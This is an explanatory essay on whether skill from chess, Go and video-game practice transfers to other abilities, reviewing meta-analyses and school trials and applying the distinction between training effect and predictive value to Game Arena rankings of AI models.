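# Transfer of game skill in people and what it implies for judging the strategic ability of AI systems

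## Transfer of skill and the two questions about game scores

Transfer of learning is the effect that practice at one activity has on performance at another. A pianist who takes up the organ, for example, starts well ahead of a beginner. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether practice also improves less related skills, such as whether learning the piano makes someone better at arithmetic. Games come up often in this debate because schools teach chess, and companies sell brain-training software, partly in the hope that the benefits will extend beyond the game. Research has mostly not supported that hope. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, concluded from their reviews that chess lessons do not reliably improve any skill other than chess.

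A similar question applies to artificial intelligence. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text. Some of their developers also have them play chess, poker and bargaining games against one another, and present the rankings as a measure of planning and of decision-making under uncertainty. Studies of chess lessons cannot by themselves establish that a model's chess ranking reflects only its skill at chess, though people who know that research may suspect so and may be right. The studies measure how practice affects the person who practises, not what a good score indicates about a player's other abilities.

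### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is improvement on tasks much like the one a person practised. In Sala and Gobet's examples, someone who knows a Samsung phone can soon manage an iPhone, and a cook who makes spaghetti Bolognese has a head start on chicken pasta. Far transfer is improvement on tasks only loosely related to the one practised, as would happen if studying Latin made someone better at mathematics. Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, cite work on this idea going back to Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth's 1901 paper on how improvement in one mental function influences others.

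The usual explanation for the difference is the common-elements theory, which holds that skill transfers to the extent that two activities share features. If so, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

Neither definition includes a way to measure distance, so people can reasonably disagree about how far apart two tasks are. Sala and colleagues point out that chess and school mathematics, which look far apart, share some content, such as the geometry of tactical patterns and the exchange values of the pieces (a rook is worth about five pawns, a bishop about three). They recommend that chess lessons meant to help with mathematics build on these features, which would bring the two tasks closer together. If such a course worked, it would be weak evidence that chess sharpens the mind in general, but decent evidence that practice with numbers and shapes improves skill with them.

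### Training effect and predictive value

If an office needs someone to fetch a box from a high shelf, it makes sense to ask the colleague who plays in a basketball league, because tall people take up the sport and do well at it. Sending the staff to basketball practice would be a poor plan, since basketball does not make adults taller.

The two plans rest on different facts about basketball. The training effect of a game is how much practising it changes other abilities. The predictive value of a game score is how well it predicts performance on something else, whatever the cause. Basketball has almost no training effect on reaching shelves, but basketball scores have considerable predictive value for it.

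The same can hold for mental abilities. Suppose 50 of 100 pupils do well on a reasoning test, and 30 of them join the chess club, along with 10 of the other pupils. Even if the club doesn't change anyone's reasoning, membership is still evidence of reasoning ability, because three-quarters of members are strong reasoners, compared with one-third of non-members.

Real chess players are rather like this imaginary club. Sala and Gobet report that players outscore non-players on tests of cognitive ability by half a standard deviation, a gap they consider moderately large, and that stronger players tend to score higher than weaker ones. They attribute this to selection, meaning that clever people are more likely to take up chess and to excel at it.

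Conversely, practising a game can improve a real-world skill even when scores are a poor guide to who has that skill. A video game about road hazards might improve every learner's driving by the same amount, while their scores depended mostly on how much they had played video games growing up.

Researchers usually express predictive value as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements move together. With a correlation of 0.5, people who are one standard deviation above average at the game will, on average, be half a standard deviation above average on the other measure. With a correlation of zero, the game score does not help predict the other measure. A correlation does not show what causes the relationship. The same correlation could arise if chess made people clever, if cleverness made people good at chess, or if attentive parents encouraged both.

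A correlation between game skill and other abilities also describes only the population in which it was measured. Strong chess is some evidence of ability at other mental tasks in people, but not in Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human and can do nothing else. So neither a correlation found in human players nor the lack of one can be assumed to hold for language models. Whatever links chess skill to other abilities in people (general intelligence, schooling, time to study) may have no counterpart in a program, or may have a stronger one.

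Training effect and predictive value are connected in one way. If practice raises a game score and nothing else, then the more someone has practised, the less their score indicates about their other abilities. A good first game of chess by a beginner is better evidence of those abilities than the same result from a heavily coached child. This matters for AI because developers can train a model on a game as heavily as they like.

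### How researchers measure a training effect

Suppose a group of pupils averages 105 on a reasoning test after a year of chess lessons, and a comparable group without lessons averages 100. To judge how large the five-point difference is, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a pupil's score and the average. The result is called the effect size. It would be 5 divided by 15, or about 0.33, on a test with a standard deviation of 15, but only 0.1 on a test with a standard deviation of 50. Effect sizes let researchers compare studies that used different tests.

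An effect of 0.33 is visible but modest. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the chess group scores at the 63rd percentile of the other group, and the two groups overlap heavily. Hedges' g, a common version of the measure, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the effect. With 20 pupils in each group, it reduces 0.333 to about 0.327.

How much a transfer study can show depends largely on what its comparison group did. A passive control group gets no substitute activity, while an active control group gets a different activity of similar length and appeal, such as drama lessons. Sala and colleagues point out that most pupils are enthusiastic about chess lessons, which may make them keener on school in general, and keener pupils get better marks. Drama lessons might have the same effect, so an experimenter who used only a passive group would credit chess with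 a benefit that any enjoyable novelty could have produced.

Sala and colleagues acknowledge that active control groups also have a weakness. If chess improves reasoning while music improves spatial skill, the two groups may end up with similar scores even though both activities worked. Partly for this reason, Sala and Gobet call for a test before the lessons begin and for both kinds of control group in the same experiment.

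Studies of this kind are often small, so reviewers combine them in a meta-analysis, which statistically pools all the studies they can find on a question. The simplest method weights each study by one divided by the square of its standard error, the likely size of its chance error. If a small study finds an effect of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3, and a large one finds 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, their weights are about 11 and 100, and the pooled effect is 0.15. A plain average would be 0.35, because it weights both studies equally.

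Sala and Gobet also used pooling to check whether the design of studies of music lessons changed their results. The pooled benefit for other skills was 0.25 standard deviations in studies with passive control groups, but only 0.03 in studies with active control groups, where the other children also had something interesting to do. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller figure (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) was −0.07 to 0.12.

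Pooling studies does not correct for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. This bias does the most damage where studies are small. With 20 pupils per group, a study has to find an effect of a little over 0.6 to pass the conventional test of statistical significance. If chess lessons had no effect, a hundred teams ran such a study, and journals accepted only the positive results that passed, two or three teams would pass by luck. Each would report an effect above 0.6, and a meta-analysis of the published studies would wrongly find a large benefit.

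### Broad strategic ability and the claim for Game Arena

Broad strategic ability means choosing well in many kinds of situation where the outcome depends on what other agents do. Planning a delivery route takes foresight but not strategic ability in this sense, because the roads do not respond to the driver. Chess takes strategic ability, but in only one kind of situation, where two players with directly opposed interests see the whole board and cannot make promises. A grandmaster may be hopeless at haggling over a house, which differs from chess in nearly every respect. Each side hides what it would accept, both lose if the deal collapses, and most of what they do is talk.

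Researchers have used chess to study machine reasoning since at least 1950, when Claude Shannon published a paper on programming a computer to play it. Google DeepMind later demonstrated its AI systems on games including Atari video games, Go and StarCraft. In August 2025, DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, which ranks AI models by their results in games against one another.

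Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that announced the launch, describes problems with existing tests. Models may have seen a fixed test's questions during training, and the test no longer separates the best models once they approach full marks. Votes by human judges avoid both problems but introduce the judges' tastes. A game has a clear winner, and it gets harder as the opponents improve. This is a good argument about measurement. The post then goes further and describes games as "a robust signal" of models' "general problem-solving intelligence".

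Google conceded in the same post that Stockfish and AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that plays several board games, would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". Nobody takes that as a sign that Stockfish has general problem-solving intelligence. The claim that Game Arena results indicate such intelligence can therefore apply only to systems that were not built for its games, and it becomes weaker the more a developer trains its model on those games.

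The arena began with chess and added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. Werewolf is a party game in which a majority of "villagers" tries to work out through conversation which players are secretly "werewolves". In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, linked chess to strategic reasoning and long-term planning, poker to managing risk, and Werewolf to "communication, negotiation, and the ability to navigate ambiguity". Kelly added that AI agents need the same Werewolf skills to work with people and other agents in business, and that mastering diverse games "demonstrates their proficiency across distinct cognitive skills".

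These claims are about what game scores predict. Nobody at Game Arena proposes that a model becomes a better colleague by playing Werewolf, and it could not, because each version of a model enters with fixed parameters and learns nothing lasting from its matches. So the failure of chess lessons to improve schoolwork does not refute Kelly's claim. To test that claim, one would have to check whether models with high Werewolf scores are better than others at the office work Kelly has in mind.

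By November 2026 the arena had grown a good deal. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Kaggle, reports on 147,015 matches among 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The ten games do not include Werewolf. They are chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, Dark Hex (a connection game in which the opponent's stones stay hidden), a bargaining game, a team word-clue game and a team coin-collecting game.

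The combined ranking gives every game equal weight and rates each model on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where the difference between two ratings determines the expected result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 313. By the formula, Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon means it should take about 59% of the points when the two meet. The top three models had not yet played poker, so their rankings are based on nine games.

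A single figure hides some large differences between games. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranks sixth of 39 models at chess but last of the 28 that have played poker, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranks 38th at chess and 12th at poker. These two cases stand out, and the paper's combined ranking barely changes when the games are averaged in other ways. Still, they show that an individual model's chess rank can be a very poor guide to how well it plays another game.

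To describe models with more than one number, Plomecka and colleagues asked fifteen AI researchers to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each game requires each of six abilities. Chess averaged 4.93 for search and planning and 0.67 for social reasoning, while poker averaged 2.93 and 4.07. The raters skipped games they did not know, so Lines of Action and the coin game received only three ratings each. A model's profile combines its results in each game with these ratings, so winning at poker counts heavily towards social reasoning and winning at chess counts very little.

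That calculation uses no results from outside the games. A high mark for social reasoning means that a model did well, compared with the other 38, at games that specialists consider socially demanding. Plomecka and colleagues describe the profiles as relative summaries of expert judgement, not absolute measurements of capability. They list among their study's limitations the assumption that one underlying strength can sum up a model's play across all ten games. Google claimed a good deal more in its launch post, which referred to "general problem-solving intelligence".

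## Chess and Go lessons and their effect on other abilities

Google's claims for Game Arena are about whether skill at games predicts other abilities, while research on chess lessons in schools tests whether learning the game improves them. Chess is an optional school subject in several countries, and the European Parliament has endorsed it as an educational tool. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Chess instruction in schools*, describe two ways the lessons might help with other subjects. Chess might strengthen general abilities such as concentration, intelligence and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), which would help in every subject. Or it might help mainly with mathematics, because the two share some content.

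If chess strengthens general abilities, pupils should gain about as much in reading as in mathematics. If the gains come from content that chess shares with mathematics, pupils should improve in mathematics and hardly at all in reading. Alternatively, any gains may be a placebo effect, caused by the novelty of the lessons rather than by the chess.

### The 2016 meta-analysis

When Gobet and Campitelli reviewed research on the effects of chess lessons in 2006, they found seven studies from the previous thirty years, only two of them in peer-reviewed journals. *Literature Review of Chess Studies* (2014), from the Chess Club and Scholastic Center of Saint Louis, pooled only eight high-quality studies, six of lessons during school hours and two of after-school clubs. Lessons during school hours had positive results for mathematics and cognitive skills, but the reviewers urged caution because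 there were so few studies.

Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, pooled 24 studies that taught chess to participants and compared them with at least one control group. This excluded comparisons between existing players and non-players. Some studies tested participants in more than one subject, so the 24 studies yielded 40 effect sizes, from 2,788 young people who had chess lessons and 2,433 who did not.

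The overall effect was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.44. The effect was largest in mathematics, at 0.38 (0.23 to 0.53), followed by cognitive skills such as intelligence and attention, at 0.33 (0.13 to 0.53), and reading, at 0.25 (0.13 to 0.37). These effects would put the average chess pupil at about the 65th percentile of the control group in mathematics and the 60th in reading. The order of the effects fits the idea that chess helps through content it shares with mathematics, but the intervals overlap considerably, and shared content does not explain the improvement in reading.

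Longer courses went with larger effects. Each extra hour of lessons added 0.0038 to the expected effect, or about 0.04 for every ten hours. Studies with at least 25 hours of lessons averaged 0.43, and shorter ones averaged 0.30. Sala and Gobet found this encouraging because they reasoned that a placebo effect comes from taking part in something new, so it should be about the same whether a course lasts ten hours or fifty. They suggested that chess might need 25 to 30 hours before it does much good.

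I would not lean on this, and nor do they for long.

The relationship between course length and benefit is barely statistically significant (the test statistic was 3.89, against a threshold of 3.84). Pupils were not randomly assigned to long or short courses, so the longer studies may have differed in other ways, such as the children's ages or the tests they sat. A child who spends a year with a keen visiting teacher may well become keener on school than one who has ten lessons. Sala and Gobet called the lack of control for placebo effects "a severe limitation" and asked for experiments that deliberately vary the length of the course.

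Taken at face value, the 0.34 effect of chess lessons is also smaller than that of many other school interventions. Sala and Gobet compared it with John Hattie's synthesis of more than 800 meta-analyses in education, in which half of all school interventions had an effect of at least 0.40.

### Why Sala and Gobet distrust the average

None of the 24 studies combined random allocation of every participant with the early test and the two control groups that Sala and Gobet call for. Only one, an unpublished study by Fried and Ginsburg, had an active control group. The children in that group attended counselling sessions, and the chess group scored only 0.10 standard deviations higher. The study tested visual and spatial skills, so it gives no information about mathematics or reading.

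The claim that the benefit of chess shrinks as studies get better is an inference from similar activities. Sala and Gobet demonstrated the shrinkage for music lessons and for working-memory training (practice at holding information in mind while using it), where the effect on other skills fell from 0.18 with passive control groups to 0.05 with active ones. One small study of chess cannot show a trend. The inference is sensible, but it is not enough to determine how much of the 0.34 effect for chess would remain in better studies.

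Sala and Gobet became more skeptical even though their pooled effect size stayed at 0.34. In March 2016 they wrote that their meta-analysis supported the idea that chess lessons improve children's skills, though they doubted how useful the lessons were. By late 2017 they had concluded that chess does not reliably improve other abilities. By then they also had the comparison with music and working memory training, and two experiments of their own. Gobet is unlikely to be biased against chess, as he is an International Master who played for the Swiss national team before he became a psychologist.

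Sala, Gobet and colleagues (2016), in *Does Chess Instruction Enhance Mathematical Ability in Children?*, grant that only the size of the improvement counts from a "whatever works" point of view, which a head teacher might take. But the cause matters for judging whether chess skill carries over to mathematics, because marks could also rise if the lessons briefly made children more enthusiastic about school.

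### The English and Danish trials

John Jerrim of the Institute of Education in London led the evaluation of a much larger trial in England. His team registered its plan with ISRCTN (2013), a public registry of trials. The team planned to recruit 100 state primary schools with many disadvantaged pupils and randomly choose 50 to receive chess lessons, while the other 50 carried on as usual. Tutors from the charity Chess in Schools and Communities would teach nine- and ten-year-olds for an hour a week over 30 weeks. The main outcome was the national mathematics test that the children would sit in June 2015, a year after the lessons ended. Because the team named this outcome in advance, it could not later pick whichever test happened to favour chess.

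In a study of about 4,000 pupils, schools that taught chess did no better than the others in mathematics, English or science. *School Chess Fails PR Test*, a Chess.com news report, adds that disadvantaged pupils showed no significant gain either.

A trial of this size would probably have detected an effect like the one in the meta-analysis. If 15% of the variation in mathematics scores lies between schools, a comparison with 50 schools of about 40 pupils in each group has a standard error of roughly 0.08 standard deviations, and less once the analysis adjusts for earlier test results. A lasting benefit of 0.38 standard deviations would have been more than four standard errors from zero.

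Sala and colleagues objected on two grounds. They argued that a benefit could have appeared in the summer of 2014 and faded by the exam, since earlier studies had tested pupils soon after their lessons. They also suspected a ceiling effect, meaning that the test was too easy to show improvement among pupils who already did well. The average mathematics mark was 70%, and about half the pupils scored above 75%. John Foley, one of the three authors, worked for the charity that taught the lessons, though this doesn't make the objections wrong.

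The objection about timing is the stronger of the two, because the trial cannot rule out a short-lived gain. Still, a gain that vanishes within a year would be a weak reason to use chess as training for the mind. The ceiling effect is less of a problem, because half the pupils had plenty of room to improve. Sala and Gobet seem to have come to a similar view. A few months later, in the paper on their own experiments, they cited the absence of any benefit in England, "not even placebo effects", as support for the view that far transfer is difficult.

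Even a placebo effect failed to appear, perhaps partly because chess replaced lessons that many children enjoy. *Chess in Primary Schools*, the Education Endowment Foundation's page on the programme it funded, describes chess as a replacement for subjects such as music or PE, which pupils in the other schools presumably still had.

In *Your move*, Rosholm, Mikkelsen and Gumede (2017) compared chess lessons with mathematics lessons among 482 children in the first three grades of five schools in Aarhus, Denmark. For 323 of them, a chess lesson replaced one of the four weekly mathematics lessons, about 30 times in all. The other 159 kept all four mathematics lessons. A mathematics teacher who also played club chess taught the chess lessons from a book called *Chess+Math*, in which a typical exercise is to count the pieces a knight can take. The children took a mathematics test before the lessons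 began and another within about two months of the end.

The chess group improved more, by between 0.10 and 0.18 standard deviations depending on the statistical model. The larger estimates were statistically significant when the model included little besides the earlier test score. Once Rosholm and colleagues also allowed for differences between schools, the estimates were 0.10 and 0.16, and neither was significant. They calculated that the study was large enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 or more, which is larger than the benefit it seems to have found.

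School principals chose which classes had chess, so the assignment was not random. The regular teacher also sometimes sat in, giving those classes a second adult. Still, the children in the chess group gave up a quarter of their mathematics lessons and did at least as well on a mathematics test, which is a respectable result. It is weak evidence of far transfer, though, because the chess lessons were partly mathematics. The gain came almost entirely from number sequences, such as working out what follows 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. Better general reasoning should have raised scores on other kinds of question too, although the test had only one problem-solving question that could have shown this.

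Rosholm and colleagues also found that children who had said they were often bored at school gained most, by 0.56 standard deviations in one model, while those who were never bored gained nothing extra. Motivation may explain this, but the children did not report being any less bored afterwards. The researchers also looked at several other subgroups, including boys, girls and the children of immigrants, and with that many comparisons some large differences are likely to arise by chance.

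### Chess against checkers and Go

Sala and Gobet (2017) set out to supply the missing active control groups with two experiments in Italian primary schools, reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* In the first, with 233 pupils, three classes had 25 hours of chess, four had 25 hours of checkers and four had only ordinary lessons. Instructors from the national chess and checkers federations taught the games. The second involved 52 pupils in three classes at one school. One class had 15 hours of chess, one had 15 hours of Go and one had neither. This time the games replaced mathematics and science lessons, and the same instructor taught both games.

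Pupils in both experiments answered six problems from an international mathematics survey before and after the lessons. The table gives their average scores out of six. The last column gives the final score adjusted for the initial score and, in the first experiment, for age.

| Experiment | Group | Before | After | After, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Chess | 1.75 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| First | Checkers | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
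| First | Ordinary lessons | 1.41 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Second | Chess | 2.13 | 2.50 | 2.30 |
| Second | Go | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| Second | Ordinary lessons | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.60 |

In the first experiment, the chess pupils finished about 0.08 standard deviations behind the checkers group and 0.13 behind the group that had ordinary lessons. Both gaps could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the comparison with ordinary lessons runs from about −0.46 to 0.20, which is consistent with a small benefit from chess but not with one of 0.38. An interval that accounted for the similarity of pupils within each class would be wider, especially since there were only eleven classes.

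There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. Sala and Gobet assigned classes to the three groups by convenience. The test was short and seems to have been hard, with average scores below two out of six. Such a crude test tends to hide small differences. A questionnaire on metacognition showed no difference between the groups either, which counts a little against the idea that chess teaches children to monitor their own thinking.

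In the second experiment, the Go class did about 0.7 standard deviations worse than the class with ordinary lessons. This gap is large, but it fell just short of significance (p = 0.052) after correction for multiple comparisons. The chess class was about 0.2 standard deviations behind ordinary lessons, which could easily be chance. Because each group had only one class, we can't distinguish an effect of Go from an effect of that particular class, its regular teacher or a bad week.

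Sala and Gobet published this experiment twice and drew somewhat different conclusions. In 2016, with two colleagues, they argued that some chess skill had carried over to mathematics, since the chess pupils, unlike the Go pupils, made up for their lost lessons. In 2017 they stressed that children seemed to benefit more from ordinary teaching than from either game. The data fit the second reading better, because the first depends on the gap between the chess and Go classes, which was not significant even before the correction (p = 0.088).

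This is very weak evidence about Go, because it comes from one class of perhaps 17 children who had 15 hours of lessons and took a six-question test. It cannot show that Go lessons harm mathematics, or that they are useless for other abilities or other learners, such as older adults. In 2016 Sala and Gobet still listed Go among the activities that future studies should compare with chess.

### Lessons that teach problem-solving

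The effect of chess lessons may depend on how the instructor teaches. Roberto Trinchero and Sala tested this in 2016 with 931 third- to fifth-grade pupils from 20 schools. According to Rosholm and colleagues, they assigned the pupils at random to three groups. One group learned chess from chess instructors who had guidance on teaching problem-solving heuristics (rules of thumb), another learned it from schoolteachers without that guidance, and the third was a control group. After six months, only the pupils whose instructors taught the heuristics had improved at mathematical problems.

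Rosholm and colleagues considered this the most impressive study in the field, and it does have a large sample and random assignment. But the two chess groups differed in their teachers as well as in the heuristics. A visiting expert may be more exciting than the usual teacher, and the experiment had no group doing a different novel activity to check for this effect.

If the result is right, though, it would suggest that playing chess does little for mathematics by itself, and that problem-solving methods carry over when they are taught explicitly. That fits the common-elements theory, since those methods are what the chess lessons and the mathematics test had in common. Sala and Gobet recommend going further and using the chessboard to introduce coordinates, card games to teach probability, and Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, to teach binary numbers.

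### Later reviews and studies

Blanch (2022), in *Chess Instruction Improves Cognitive Abilities and Academic Performance*, gathered 45 studies from nineteen countries, with 12,705 participants. The average effect was 0.57 (interval 0.13 to 1.06), well above Sala and Gobet's figure. Blanch nevertheless doubted the underlying results, and complained that researchers had ignored the theory of transfer, fallen short of good experimental design and relied too heavily on significance tests.

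Part of the problem is low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect. If chess lessons had a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study with 20 pupils in each group would have only about a one in ten chance of reaching significance, and any study that did would exaggerate the effect at least threefold.

Blanch found that studies of school performance had lower statistical power, more false positives and more publication bias than studies of cognitive ability, so the evidence is weakest on the question that interests schools most. He also noted that the 2016 meta-analysis found larger effects in peer-reviewed studies. This could be because journals prefer positive results, or because peer-reviewed studies used better lessons or tests. He still suggests that chess might be worth teaching regularly whatever its effect on other subjects, and says that nobody has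 properly studied the near transfer that chess is more likely to produce.

Some more recent studies report benefits, but they do not fix these weaknesses. *Research on the application of chess teaching in the intellectual development* (2025) reports that young children who had chess lessons improved in attention, memory, logical thinking, patience and self-discipline. Such broad gains could come from chess itself, but also from children enjoying the lessons and trying harder on every test. *Chess classes and executive function skills in 5–6 years old children* (Yakushina, Chichinina and Dolgikh, 2025) compared 44 children who attended chess classes with 44 who did not. The chess group had better working memory for what they saw and where they saw it, though the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.05). The researchers suggest that the classes may be responsible, but they tested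 the children only once, so it is just as possible that parents send children with good memories to chess.

### What a few dozen hours can show

The pupils in the English, Danish and Italian trials were beginners who had 15 to 30 hours of lessons. A strong club player has usually spent thousands of hours on the game. The trials are therefore good evidence about the effects of a school chess course, but much weaker evidence about how years of serious play affect the mind.

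The 2016 meta-analysis linked more lesson hours to larger benefits, but that link cannot be used to estimate the effect of much longer training. If each hour added 0.0038 standard deviations, a thousand hours would add 3.8, enough to turn an average child into one of the best mathematicians in a city. The gain per hour must shrink at some point, and studies of short courses cannot show when.

Sala and his co-authors suspect that the benefit of chess practice to other abilities levels off early. Children who are still learning to add may benefit from counting up the value of captured pieces, because chess and arithmetic overlap at that stage. A calculus student gains nothing from Lucena's method, a technique for winning certain endings with a rook and a pawn. On this account, the beginners in the trials were the people most likely to benefit, and more practice would have helped them less and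 less. The argument is plausible, but no experiment has tested it, because researchers cannot randomly assign children to ten years of chess.

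## Video-game training and the pooled evidence on cognitive training

Hardly any of the experiments on chess lessons gave the comparison group something equally enjoyable to do. Video-game researchers can do this easily by having one group play a shooting game and another play a different commercial game for the same number of hours. They have run dozens of such experiments and still disagree about the results. *Psychological Bulletin* published two meta-analyses of overlapping sets of studies at about the same time. Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet (2018) called theirs *Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability*. Bediou, Adams and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Meta-Analysis of Action Video Game Impact on Perceptual, Attentional, and Cognitive Skills* that playing action games improves attention and spatial skills.

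### Players, non-players and trainees

Sala and colleagues gathered studies up to the end of 2016 and asked 135 researchers for unpublished data, which 25 supplied. They ran three meta-analyses. The first pooled correlations between people's video-game skill and their scores on cognitive tests. The second compared players with non-players. The third pooled experiments that taught a game to people with little or no experience of it and compared them with a control group, so it is the only one that directly measures the effect of training. The tests covered attention, spatial ability, memory, reasoning and cognitive control (such as switching between tasks or holding back a habitual response).

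| Kind of study | Studies | Participants | Pooled result | Corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game skill and cognitive ability, among players | 66 | 8,141 | r = 0.07 | r = 0.05 |
| Players compared with non-players | 98 | 6,166 | g = 0.33 | g = 0.18 |
| Training experiments | 63 | 3,286 | g = 0.07 | g = −0.01 |

The corrected figures come from trim-and-fill. If you plot each result against its standard error, small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the average, so the plot should look like a symmetrical funnel. Publication bias leaves one side of the funnel thin. Trim-and-fill estimates how many results are missing, adds them as mirror images of those on the other side, and recalculates the average. In the comparison of players with non-players, it added 73 results to the 315 that Sala and colleagues had collected. The correction lowered the average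 player's standing from the 63rd percentile of non-players to the 57th.

A lopsided funnel plot can have causes other than publication bias; small studies might train people more intensively, for example. So Sala and colleagues also used selection models, which assume that significant results are more likely to be published and estimate the average after correcting for this. Depending on how strong a bias they assumed, the estimated gap between players and non-players ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, and the estimated effect of training from −0.11 to 0.06.

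The correlation of 0.07 combines two different measures of game skill. Where researchers asked people how many hours a week they played, the correlation with cognitive ability was only 0.03. Where they used scores in the game itself, it was 0.16 (interval 0.12 to 0.20), and 0.24 for spatial ability. Hours of play are a poor measure of skill because many people play a lot but play badly, so 0.16 is the better estimate of how well a game score predicts cognitive ability. It is still a weak relationship, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in test scores.

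The gap between players and non-players may be due to selection, as it probably is in chess. It also seems to be mostly in speed. On tasks that recorded both reaction time and accuracy, players were ahead by 0.46 standard deviations in reaction time but only 0.05 in accuracy.

The training experiments avoid the problem of selection, and their pooled effect is tiny. At 0.07, it would move an average person to the 53rd percentile. The results varied little more than they would by chance, and neither random assignment nor hours of training made a detectable difference to the effect. Sala and colleagues count the finding on hours as further evidence against a training effect, because a real benefit should grow with practice. That inference is reasonable, though few experiments lasted long enough to test well whether the benefit grows.

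### The case for action games

Bediou and colleagues think that asking what video games in general do to the mind makes as little sense as asking how food affects the body. Their analysis covers only action games, which they define as first-person and third-person shooters such as *Call of Duty*. These games are fast, fill the screen with distractions, and require players to switch between concentrating on one target and watching the whole scene.

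They also set strict conditions for training experiments. Participants had to train for at least eight hours over at least eight days, the control group had to play another commercial game, and the final test had to come at least 24 hours after the last session, so that any excitement from playing would have worn off. They left older adults' results out of the main analysis, partly because commercial shooters are too hard for many older people. In one experiment they describe, older adults who were supposed to play an action game for 60 hours averaged ten.

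With these restrictions, habitual players of action games outscored non-players by 0.55 standard deviations across 89 studies. In 22 training studies of young adults, those who trained on action games scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who trained on other games (interval 0.09 to 0.59). The benefit was clearest in spatial cognition (0.45) and in top-down attention (0.31), which means deliberately directing attention, for example to find a target in a crowded display. Training effects on perception, multitasking and verbal skills were not distinguishable from zero.

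Bediou and colleagues were also concerned about publication bias. Trim-and-fill reduced their estimates by about 30%, which would bring the training effect down to 0.23. The paper's abstract describes published effects as 30% larger than those in the full literature, but this understates the problem, because an estimate that has to fall by 30% was more than 40% too high. Another method, which extrapolates from the observed studies to a hypothetical one with no sampling error, suggested even more bias, and some of its corrected effects were negative. The team found this perplexing and suspected the method.

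The reviewers found only one unpublished training study, and its participants did worse after training on an action game than after playing *Tetris*. They attribute this to *Tetris* itself training people to rotate shapes, which is what most of the tests in that study measured. They may well be right, but with only one unpublished study among 21 sources, there are probably others they did not find.

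The most awkward result is the difference between laboratories. Daphne Bavelier, one of the paper's senior authors, leads a laboratory that did much of the early work on action games. Training studies from her laboratory had an average effect of 1.03, while those from all other laboratories averaged 0.20 (interval −0.07 to 0.47). An effect of 1.03 would take the average trainee to the 85th percentile of the control group, a surprisingly large gain from a few dozen hours of play.

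Longer training may explain the large effects found by Bavelier's laboratory. More than 80% of its studies trained people for over 30 hours, while more than 90% of the other studies used less, which may be too little to work. The laboratory's tests or participants may also favor large effects, or its early successes may have been partly luck. The existing data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Bediou and colleagues ask other groups to run longer studies. Bavelier also declared a seat on the scientific advisory board of Akili Interactive, a company that develops video games as medical treatments, which is a reason to want independent replication but not to dismiss her results.

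### Why the two teams disagree

Comparing Sala and colleagues' 0.07 with Bediou and colleagues' 0.34 is misleading because the 0.07 averages many kinds of games and control groups. Sala and colleagues also reported a narrower estimate, from experiments that tested action-game training against training on other games. The table shows this estimate beside the results from Bediou and colleagues.

| Outcome | Sala and colleagues | Bediou and colleagues |
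|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) | 0.34 (0.09 to 0.59) |
| Attention | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.38) | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| Spatial ability | −0.04 (−0.26 to 0.18) | 0.45 (0.12 to 0.77) |

The two estimates for attention are close, given the uncertainty in each, but the estimates for spatial ability conflict. Part of that conflict must come from the choice of studies, because Sala and colleagues included racing games, older participants and experiments with less than three hours of training.

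The teams also counted outcomes differently. Many tests record both speed and accuracy. Where the original researchers had not said which mattered more, Bediou and colleagues kept whichever effect was larger, and Sala and colleagues kept both. Keeping only one can be sensible, since accuracy has little room to improve on an easy test. But choosing the larger of two noisy estimates tends to exaggerate a small positive effect.

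They also calculated effect sizes differently. Sala and colleagues divided the extra gain by the standard deviation of people's scores before training. Bediou and colleagues mostly had to use the standard deviation of the changes, because most studies reported little else. On a reliable test, people's scores before and after training are similar, so the changes vary much less than the scores do. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation of the changes is √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.63, times that of the scores. The same gain would then be 0.10 by the first method and 0.16 by the second.

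Technical choices like these were still unsettled several years later. *Effects of action video game play on cognitive skills* (2023), an update that Bediou coordinated, gave two reasons for redoing the work. There was considerably more data, and earlier meta-analyses had left some questions unresolved, including procedural ones.

In *Cognitive training does not enhance general cognition*, Sala and Gobet (2019) dismissed earlier positive meta-analyses for using poor formulas and correcting inadequately for bias. They criticized Bediou and colleagues less harshly, mainly pointing to the asymmetric funnel plot that the team had itself reported. Several estimates of the effect of action games are near 0.2, including the corrected estimate from Bediou and colleagues, the average from laboratories other than Bavelier's, and Sala and Gobet's own uncorrected estimate for attention. A small benefit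 is therefore possible, though Sala and Gobet's estimate for attention is no longer clearly above zero after correction.

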